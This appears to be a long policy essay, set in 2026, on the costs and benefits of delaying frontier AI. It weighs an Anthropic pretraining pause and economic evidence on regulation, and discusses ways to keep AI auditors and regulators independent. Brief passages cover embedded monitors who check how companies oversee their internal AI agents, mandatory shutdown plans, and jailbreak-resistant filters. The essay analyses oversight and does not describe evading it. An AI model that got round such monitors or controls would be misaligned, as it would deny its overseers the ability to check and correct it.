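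A delay improves safety through what researchers learn during the extra months. If they learned nothing, a delay could be harmful, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models. Audits alone don't slow the race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

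The argument about racing China concerns the same term, the safety gained by acting alone. Amodei writes in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports Anthropic's statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

Suppose the leading American developer's AI would carry a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a Chinese rival's would carry 4 percent, and that only the first AI to arrive matters. A delay that cuts the American risk to 1 percent is a clear gain as long as it is shorter than the American lead. If the delay is longer, the rival arrives first and the risk rises to 4 percent. Δp is then negative, and the delay makes the world more dangerous as well as poorer.

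Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026) on the forum LessWrong. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

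That paper models what a country could do with a year. In its main scenario, a developer first puts its spare computing power into safety research, then uses the larger supply of chips it has by then to catch up with the original schedule's pace. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers receive 13 percent less value over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can keep the monthly risk under the chosen ceiling within the year.

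The race argument also depends on the assumption that only the first powerful AI matters. If Chinese developers build equally powerful AI six months later, their 4 percent risk remains no matter who wins. An American lead reduces that risk only if the United States can use its own AI to defend against theirs, or to persuade them to build more carefully. Otherwise, giving up safety for speed adds an American risk without reducing the Chinese one.

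Rivals might also slow down in response. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) agrees that the American lead is too short for the United States to act alone for long, since he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He still wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

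There is little evidence about how China would respond to an American pause, because the United States has not tried one. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. These steps show some willingness to cooperate but are far from an agreement on how fast to develop AI. In a two-company model that Gan summarises, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, but that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A company that can't see whether its rival has slowed down has less reason to slow down itself.

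### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is a small real-world example of one company slowing down alone. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

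Waiting periods delay automation more in the same model. If a company waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimated delays are all medians of very wide ranges.

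A delay of 2 to 3 days also costs the public almost nothing. If AI's benefits arrive that much later and are worth 2 percent of annual output, the delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of a catastrophe by about one in 150,000. Anthropic says it is using the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. If that work makes the model even slightly harder to steal or less likely to misbehave, the delay could pass that test without slowing the rest of the industry.

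The delay may do more harm to Anthropic than to overall AI progress. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the estimate of 2 to 3 days, because customers can switch to a competitor whose model is ready sooner even if AI as a whole advances almost as fast as before.

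## What regulation has done to innovation

Economists who model delay usually have to assume a figure for what people lose by waiting. Studies of older rules can help, because they measure what happened to patents, new products and investment after a government tightened the law.

### French companies with 49 employees

French labour law becomes much more demanding once a company has 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to test whether such rules discourage innovation. If they do, the effect should be strongest just below 50 employees, where a successful invention could push a company over the threshold.

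The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Companies of different sizes differ in other ways, so the economists also followed companies whose export markets suddenly grew. Companies usually respond to a bigger market by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

Using a model fitted to these results, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. That would cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The model counts the rules only as a cost and leaves out any benefit to employees.

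The rules reduced the number of minor inventions but not of radical ones, which the economists identified by how often later patents cited them or how novel the text of their patents was. A company that expects a huge success will accept the cost of growing past 50 employees. The $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws might work similarly. It could discourage a developer from making small improvements that would take it just over the threshold, but it would be unlikely to discourage one from trying to become the next OpenAI.

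### Apps and start-ups after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how organisations may use personal data. Like the AI Act, it applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and new app launches fell by 47.2 percent. The drop in new apps matters more, because the apps that disappeared had few users. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. The economists estimated that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the value they get from apps beyond what they pay. This estimate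 doesn't count the value of better privacy.

Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), disputed that the GDPR caused the decline in apps on Google's store. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, its first purge on that scale in ten years. The decline began weeks before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store, which the law also covered, had no similar drop. Google's purge may therefore explain most of the disappearances.

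The evidence on new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the law covered any app with European users, wherever it came from, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. In the economists' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The law clearly stopped some products, though perhaps far fewer than the headline figures suggest.

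In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared investment in European technology start-ups with investment in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the law took effect. A press release from DCI, which supported the research, reports 26.1 percent fewer deals a month in the EU and 33.8 percent less money per deal. The declines were largest among new companies, those that relied on data and those that sold to consumers.

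These declines are relative to deals elsewhere. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*, the number of European deals was roughly flat from 2017 to 2018 while deals elsewhere grew by about 50 percent. Part of the gap may reflect a boom elsewhere unrelated to privacy law. The method can also count the same deals twice. If investors move ten deals from Europe to America, the gap widens by twenty although Europe has lost only ten. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a 2025 follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, found that American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to invest alone, so start-ups may have lost experienced backers as well as money.

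### The 1962 drug law

The best-known evidence on approval before sale comes from medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over human trials and removed the deadline for its decisions. The average number of new drugs per year fell from 41.5 in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

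Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 law. Peltzman therefore attributed the whole decline in new drugs to the law. Peltzman also argued that the lost drugs were not mostly ineffective, because sales of ineffective drugs should have fallen as doctors found out they didn't work, and this had seldom happened even before the law. Peltzman concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

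At a 1973 hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans lacked. Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol, but wouldn't produce a list, because much of the loss lay in drugs that nobody had developed. Practolol later turned out to cause severe eye and abdominal damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

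A better objection is that Peltzman attributed the whole gap between the prediction and the outcome to the law. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies more cautious, and researchers may have used up the easier discoveries. To separate these causes, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that the American law had multiplied the cost of developing a drug by about 2.3. On this evidence, the law caused a large part of the decline but not all of it.

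Some of the harm came from slow FDA approvals. The average approval time rose from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for meeting performance goals. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) cites research finding that the 1992 reforms greatly benefited consumers with little loss of safety. But more funding alone doesn't always speed up approvals. After a similar deal for generic drugs in 2012, the median approval time rose from 32 to 42 months in three years.

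### Can rules prompt innovation?

In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Pollution can be a sign of wasted materials, and a rule may push managers to find savings they had overlooked. Economists replied that a company shouldn't need a law to make it take an easy profit. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec et al., 2011) describes reasons why it might need one. Managers put off changes that cost money now and pay off later, and companies underinvest in research that rivals can copy.

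Porter's argument has a weak form, that well-designed rules prompt innovation, and a strong form, that this innovation often more than pays for the cost of compliance. The evidence for the weak form is fairly good. One study reviewed by Ambec and colleagues found that research spending rose by 0.15 percent for each 1 percent rise in the cost of controlling pollution. That study found no effect on the total number of patents, but several other studies found an increase in patents for environmental technology. This is a modest result, since engineers who design cleaner chimneys might otherwise have invented something else.

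The strong form has less support. A survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries found that the innovation prompted by environmental rules improved business performance, but not enough to offset the rules' direct cost. Some benefits may take years to appear. In 17 Quebec industries, productivity fell in the first year after rules tightened, but by the fourth year it had risen by more than enough to make up the loss. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect.

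Flexible rules work better than prescriptive ones. In 1990 the United States stopped telling power plants which technology to use against sulphur dioxide and let them trade permits to emit it. Plants could switch to cleaner coal if that was cheaper, and compliance cost much less than expected. California's SB 53 similarly lets AI developers choose their own safety methods, but nobody can measure catastrophic AI risk as directly as regulators could measure a plant's sulphur emissions.

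Safety rules can also enlarge a market by giving customers a reason to trust it. Peltzman noted that certifying drugs might have had this effect but didn't find it. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found it among restaurants in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). After Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, revenue rose 5.7 percent at those with an A and fell about 1 percent at those with a C.

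Jin and Leslie also reported a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader later overturned that result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in southern California before grading began, and admissions then fell even in neighbouring counties that had not introduced grading. Apparently, a safety label can attract customers even if it does not improve safety.

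### What complying with AI rules costs

Estimates of the EU AI Act's cost differ partly because the act regulates different things. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, apply to many small companies. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, predicted that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. The center relied on a study for the European Commission that estimated the act would add up to 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS, the think tank that had led the study, objected that 17 percent was a maximum, for companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

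Intellera (2022), a consultancy, built on the same study and warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple small companies. Germany's Federal Statistical Office later estimated that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Fixed costs like these burden small companies most.

For general-purpose models, compliance costs are small compared with the cost of training. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated them at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, but it based the estimate on the most demanding version of the Act then under negotiation.

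The cost is low partly because developers had already done some of the work. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared a draft of the EU code with companies' own policies. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies. Companies may not follow their written policies, however, so the extra cost could be higher.

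There are fewer estimates for the American state laws. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, asked several language models to estimate the work that New York's RAISE Act would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year afterwards. The method is rough, and legislators have since changed the bill. Even so, 2,810 hours at $300 an hour would cost $843,000, less than Anthropic took in every seven minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

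Requiring approval before release would cost far more, because the developer would have to wait as well as do the paperwork. Suppose again that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1 percent, or about $13 million a week. A twelve-week review would cost the company $156 million in sales, about 185 times the cost of the paperwork. A 27-month review, like the FDA's in the late 1960s, would be far too slow for AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models could handle tasks about 180 times as long by the time the reviewed model reached the public.

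Mulligan adds a harm that Peltzman left out. While patients wait for an approved treatment, some turn to remedies that the FDA does not control and that may be useless or dangerous. People waiting for an approved AI model could similarly turn to open-weight models that no regulator can recall.

### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have had to wait for several AI products, but mostly because of privacy and competition law.

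| Product | United States | European Union | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition (Digital Markets Act) |
| Apple's live translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Competition (Digital Markets Act) |

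Meta has also withheld some open-weight models that process images. Its licences for Llama 3.2 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025 did not let companies based in the EU use these models directly. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

The delays are real, but their causes are less certain. A company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it for a late launch, even though translation or a shortage of computing power may have contributed. The table leaves out products that launched everywhere at once, so it can't show how common delays are. Europeans can also lose access under other countries' rules, as they did when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an American export order.

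It is not yet clear how the AI Act has affected investment. In September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, although the heads of both companies had asked the EU to pause parts of the act. The deal shows that at least one European developer could still raise money under the act, though it might have raised more under lighter rules.

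### Whether SB 53 changed anything

SB 53 has most visibly affected the documents companies publish. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework to go with its existing voluntary safety policy. Evidence of changes to products is harder to find. The law didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards. The pauses in training that OpenAI and Anthropic announced later in the year went beyond anything the law requires.

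AI also kept improving quickly during the law's first year, so SB 53 can't have slowed it dramatically. A smaller effect would be hard to detect because, as with the GDPR, the law covers every large developer that serves the market, which leaves researchers no similar group outside it for comparison. They could instead ask developers when each model was ready and when it was released, and check whether the gap grew after January 2026.

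### How far the older evidence applies

The GDPR affects almost anyone who runs a website or an app. The EU's code of practice was written in the expectation that its strictest chapter would cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time, according to interface, a European think tank, although about 33 models were above the compute threshold in 2025. Janßen and colleagues' estimate depends on thousands of small developers each trying something that might succeed. A rule for a few large companies doesn't put those developers off directly, but it can still affect them because thousands of start-ups build products on the leading models, and a delay to one model delays all the products that need it.

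The GDPR studies are a better guide to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which apply to many small companies, and the drug studies are a better guide to a licence to train or release a model. Neither drug study gives a figure that applies directly to AI. Peltzman's estimate of the net cost covers the requirement to prove that drugs work, not that they are safe, whereas an AI licence would mainly be meant to prevent a catastrophe.

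The drug law also shows how officials come to neglect lost innovation. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said the agency couldn't find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. People who would have benefited from a drug that never reached the market usually don't know it, so they can't testify as injured patients can. An AI regulator may hear about lost products more often, because AI companies have the most to gain from publicising them, but those companies also have an interest in exaggerating the losses.

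### Does safety work help products spread?

Some safety research has made AI more useful. Researchers concerned about AI safety helped develop a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers, partly to make the models follow human intentions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT.

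Other safeguards make a product slightly worse for ordinary users. In 2025 Anthropic reported that filters against dangerous requests had cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around its model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent. The filters also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Business customers might accept these drawbacks for a model that is harder to misuse, but the tests did not measure the effect on sales.

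No law required either company to do this work. To find out whether regulation speeds adoption, researchers would need to test whether hospitals, banks and other cautious customers adopt AI sooner when an outside body has checked it. Illinois's audits may allow such a test from 2028, if customers can tell a thorough audit from a lenient one.

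## Ways to keep regulators and auditors independent

From 2028, Illinois will require every large AI developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The developer will choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reports a problem could lose a client. Economists have tested a way to remove this conflict of interest in an older industry, where they could check whether auditors' reports were accurate.

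### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a study done with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

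The rules for auditors were strict. They had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and competition had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors evidently skipped many of the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely used them.

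The economists randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a real audit and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
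- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 80 percent, to about 6 percent. The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

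Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came mostly from better incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business, even if someone repeated their readings. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

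### Applying the result to AI audits

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result |
| What the regulator sees | The auditor's report | The auditor's report, plus summaries of each auditor's accuracy | A redacted copy of the report |

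Illinois has banned audit fees that depend on a good report, but a developer that dislikes an honest report can still hire a different auditor the next year. To prevent this, the state could collect a fee from developers and assign auditors itself. New York already plans a similar fee, which would charge large developers for its AI office's running costs.

Repeat checks would need more changes. If an auditor has two AI clients, audits each once a year, and the state repeats one audit in five, the auditor would face a check only once every two and a half years on average. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would work better, though the people repeating them would need access to the same confidential records as the auditor.

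The Gujarat method suits Illinois's audits, which only check compliance, better than the wider judgements that the FRONTIER Act would ask of its licensed verifiers. Two teams checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised should agree, just as two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar results. But honest experts could disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and if auditors' pay depended on agreeing with the checkers, they would have a reason to guess what the checkers would say.

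Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, far more than the number of organisations that can examine a frontier AI developer. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. An honest report on an AI company will also change little unless the company expects the state to act on it.

California has focused on who may work as an auditor. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills in September. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and will bar anyone unregistered from doing the audits the bill covers. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime before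 national and international standards were ready.

A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, and California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says the new rules include standards of independence and integrity. But certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them.

### Private regulators that compete

A government could also have private companies do more of the regulating. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set safety targets, license private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking whether companies met the targets. The proposal is meant for governments that can't keep up with the technology or recruit enough experts.

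Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) tested the idea in *Both Eyes Open* with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. A regulator can pay for good tools and staff, but if it doesn't, it catches no unsafe companies. AI companies can see whether it has paid for them. Some companies always develop AI safely, some never do, and some do so only when the regulator has good tools and staff.

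Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. In their model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because companies learn to behave when a good regulator is watching. The regulator then has nobody to catch and earns no bounty, so it stops investing, and the companies become careless again.

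Suppose that regulating a developer well costs $1 million more than doing it badly, and the government pays $2 million. A good regulator keeps $1 million after its extra costs. A bad one keeps the whole $2 million if nobody notices its failure, and nothing if the government finds out. Being good therefore pays only if the government would discover more than half of such failures. In general, it pays when

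q × g > c

where q is the chance that the government discovers a missed danger, g is its payment and c is the extra cost of doing the job well. If the payment were $10 million, a 10 percent chance would be enough to break even. However, Bova and colleagues caution against very generous payments, because these could lead regulators to slow down AI companies when the risks are low.

The government would still need its own experts to find what the private regulators missed. Bova and colleagues accept this, and describe regulatory markets as an addition to government monitoring. In their model, regulatory markets with this monitoring balance risk and overregulation better than direct government regulation does.

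One of the main objections to regulatory markets is that private regulators would compete to be lenient. The model provides little evidence about this because it assigns companies to regulators instead of letting companies choose. It also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than frontier AI has or is likely to have soon.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary certification. A developer could ask a licensed private body to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The private bodies would set different technical standards and compete on cost and on ways of checking compliance.

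Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which kind of oversight works best. Several private bodies could try different methods at once. They could examine a whole company, including its internal practices, instead of waiting for a model to cross a compute threshold. They could also pass safety information between developers that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

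But the developer would again choose who judged it, and would have even more to gain from a lenient judgement, because a certificate would protect it from lawsuits. Under a similar arrangement in Gujarat, plants bought reports for less than the cost of an inspection. Duflo and colleagues cite research that suggests a similar problem in credit ratings. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors, and found that the gap between their ratings was wider when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

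Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among certifiers. They would work only if the government were willing to act against a certifier that many companies relied on. A careless developer could also opt out of certification, though it could then still be sued. If a certifier missed a problem, someone harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model might be unable to sue the developer.

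### Giving public interest groups a formal role

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. The group would get the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Tripartism is meant for cases in which a regulator and a company have become too close.

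Laffont and Tirole's model of bribery helps explain why an outside group could make bribing officials unprofitable. Suppose secrecy is worth $90 million to a company, which must spend $3 to give officials $1 of benefit. If the officials value their reward for reporting at $20 million, the company can buy their silence for $60 million. If an outside group has the same evidence and also values revealing it at $20 million, silencing both costs $120 million, which is more than secrecy is worth to the company.

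There is some evidence from workplace safety, where American law lets a workers' representative accompany government inspectors. The economist David Weil found in *Enforcing OSHA: The Role of Labor Unions* (1991) that unionised factories were more likely to be inspected than non-union ones, and that the inspections were more thorough. But union members work in the factory and their own safety is at stake. An AI charity would lack both advantages and would depend on donors, some of whom may have made their money in AI. This dependence could weaken it. Hendrycks complained that safety groups feared losing funds if they criticised Anthropic.

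Ayres and Braithwaite proposed to guard against capture of the group itself by letting other groups compete for its place. They also recognised that a very zealous group could block a sensible compromise. For AI, a state could allow an approved group to read unredacted safety frameworks and audits in a secure room, and to sue if the attorney general did not sue. More people would then see confidential material, so the group would need some of the same security as an evaluator.

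### Paying for experts inside government

All the arrangements described so far need someone in government who can recognise a bad audit. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, warns that AI capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them. Taylor, who set up the American testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised tests. Shared tests would make results easier to compare, and regulators would not each have to design their own. But a developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it, so regulators would also need staff who can devise new ones.

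A hundred specialists paid $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of the $68 billion that Anthropic earns in a year at its recent pace. Winning political approval would be harder, because few legislatures will pay a model tester several times as much as a judge. A fee on developers could fund the salaries, but it should follow a fixed formula, because an industry that negotiates the budget can ask for something in return.

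Funding doesn't protect an agency from politicians either. A proposed California ballot measure would create an independent AI Safety Commission to regulate certain developers, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. An independent commission might resist the kind of pressure the White House put on the federal testing centre. But it could still come to serve the industry, as Stigler thought the Civil Aeronautics Board had, even though that board was also an independent agency.

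### Limits on changing sides

An official who hopes for a job with a company may go easy on it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other likely employers.

The revolving door between regulators and industry can make officials tougher when they want to show future employers their skill. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers who brought accounting cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the full sample, the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement, apparently because the lawyers were advertising their ability, though there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.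 An AI official might similarly impress future employers by finding a flaw that an AI company had missed.

Companies also hire former officials for their contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measured the value of such contacts. When a US senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24 percent of their revenue on average.

American law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year. The waiting period reduces the value of their contacts, but it doesn't stop an official from favouring a company that will still be hiring when the period ends. A ban on working for any company the official had regulated would address that more directly, and it could also cover auditors. An American accounting firm already can't audit a public company if the company's chief financial officer worked on its audit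 for the firm within the previous year.

Strict limits on officials moving to AI companies would discourage some specialists from joining the government. Someone who can test a frontier model may have only a handful of places to work, and a two-year ban could rule out most of them. The state could pay former officials during the ban, or bar them only from working on matters they had handled in government.

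### Making lobbying visible

Disclosure is a milder remedy. It lets other people respond to what companies tell officials, though it doesn't prevent companies from influencing them. Canadian lobbyists, unlike American ones, must name the senior officials they spoke to, in monthly reports that also give the subject of the conversation. A legislature could go further and publish any draft text it received from outsiders.

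Within days of its draft bill leaking, Anthropic promised to narrow the bill's preemption clause, a small example of how publicity can change a proposal. Publishing the draft earlier might have led to earlier changes.

Disclosure works only if someone reads the reports, and companies can afford to hire more readers than their critics can. Disclosure rules might also push some conversations into channels the rules don't cover. Officials could learn less if companies stopped sharing candid technical advice, so the rules would need an exception for genuine secrets, but not for a company's requests to change the law.

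### Leaving the states free to act

If one regulator is weak or captured, another can still step in. California dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 in 2025, and Illinois adopted them the next year. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would probably have stopped both states from enforcing their laws. When states can set their own rules, a company seeking a weak rule also has to win in several places.

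State regulators aren't always tougher. Many American banks have a state and a federal supervisor who take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to show that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. One likely reason is that state officials worry more about the local economy. Officials in California, where many of the largest AI companies are based, may feel the same pressure. A federal minimum that states can exceed would guard against lenient states as well as a lenient Congress, but companies would have to follow more than one set of rules.

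### California's proposals of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that combine several of these safeguards. Newsom had ordered the work in September, and the four outside experts who advised on it included Hadfield. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims, an approach that Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify". The announcement by the Governor of California describes a much larger role for the state:

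- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent bodies would test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more incidents and have a verified plan for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

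Hashim and colleagues say the outside oversight includes independent monitors inside the laboratories. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum. On the same day as Newsom's request, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed independent verification and controls on training and internal use among the gaps in Britain's rules.

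Evaluators working inside a company could see problems that never show up in tests of a finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends giving evaluators the kind of access to systems, staff and documents that employees have. They would examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the company's models behave as intended. The work would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

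GovAI argues that evaluators embedded in a company can work under stronger security controls on its premises, which would partly address the companies' objection about secrecy. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see things as the staff do, like the bank examiners in Kwak's account of cultural capture. Moving them between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but each move would bring someone who knows one company's secrets into a competitor's offices.

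There may also be too few monitors. Anthropic has six METR employees working in its offices. Placing six people at each of eight developers would take 48, more than the 36 in the EU AI Office's model-evaluation unit in July. California would compete for monitors with the companies, other governments and the new auditing firms. It could start with the two or three developers whose models seem most dangerous and add others as it trained more people.

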